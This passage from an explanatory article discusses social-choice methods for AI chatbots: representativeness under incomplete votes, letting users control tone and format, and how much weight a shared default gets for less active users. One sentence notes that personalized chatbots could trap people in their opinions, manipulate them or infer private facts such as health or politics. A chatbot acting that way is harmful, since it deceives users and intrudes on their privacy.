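A developer can also check whether the missing votes matter. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) distinguishes a selection that is representative however the incomplete ballots are filled in from one that is representative only if they are filled in a certain way. For one type of incomplete ballot, a computer can test for both efficiently. If a selection passes only the weaker test, calling it representative requires a guess about the missing votes.

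### Serving each person separately

Much of this difficulty disappears if the chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Gârbacea would have chatbots follow individual preferences on matters that mainly affect the reader, such as tone, length, format and technical level. The argument from stakes supports this, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that people should have full control over matters in which only they have a stake. A majority therefore shouldn't decide how long one woman's answers are.

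Gârbacea would keep some things the same for everyone, including factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to other people. She would let a chatbot adapt on value-laden and sensitive topics only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has learned about them. She acknowledges that personalized chatbots could trap people in their current opinions, manipulate them or infer private facts such as their health or politics.

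Several decisions remain shared even then. Someone has to draw the line between personal and common matters, and people will disagree about where it belongs. Advice on confronting a neighbor also affects the neighbor. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* compares separate AI systems to a dinner party that splits up between restaurants. Splitting up works for dinner, but a government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals may conflict.

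Users also share the default, which a personalized chatbot needs for new users and relies on most for people who have given little data. With the shrinkage formula at $k = 20$, the default makes up 80% of the estimate for someone with five comparisons and 29% for someone with 50. The default therefore matters more to less active people than to active people, whose own data largely replace it, but a pooled fit gives less active people the least influence over it. If the ten people were weighted in proportion to how much each depends on the default, the share for A would be 0.19, compared with 0.40 when each person counts once and 0.87 in the pooled fit.
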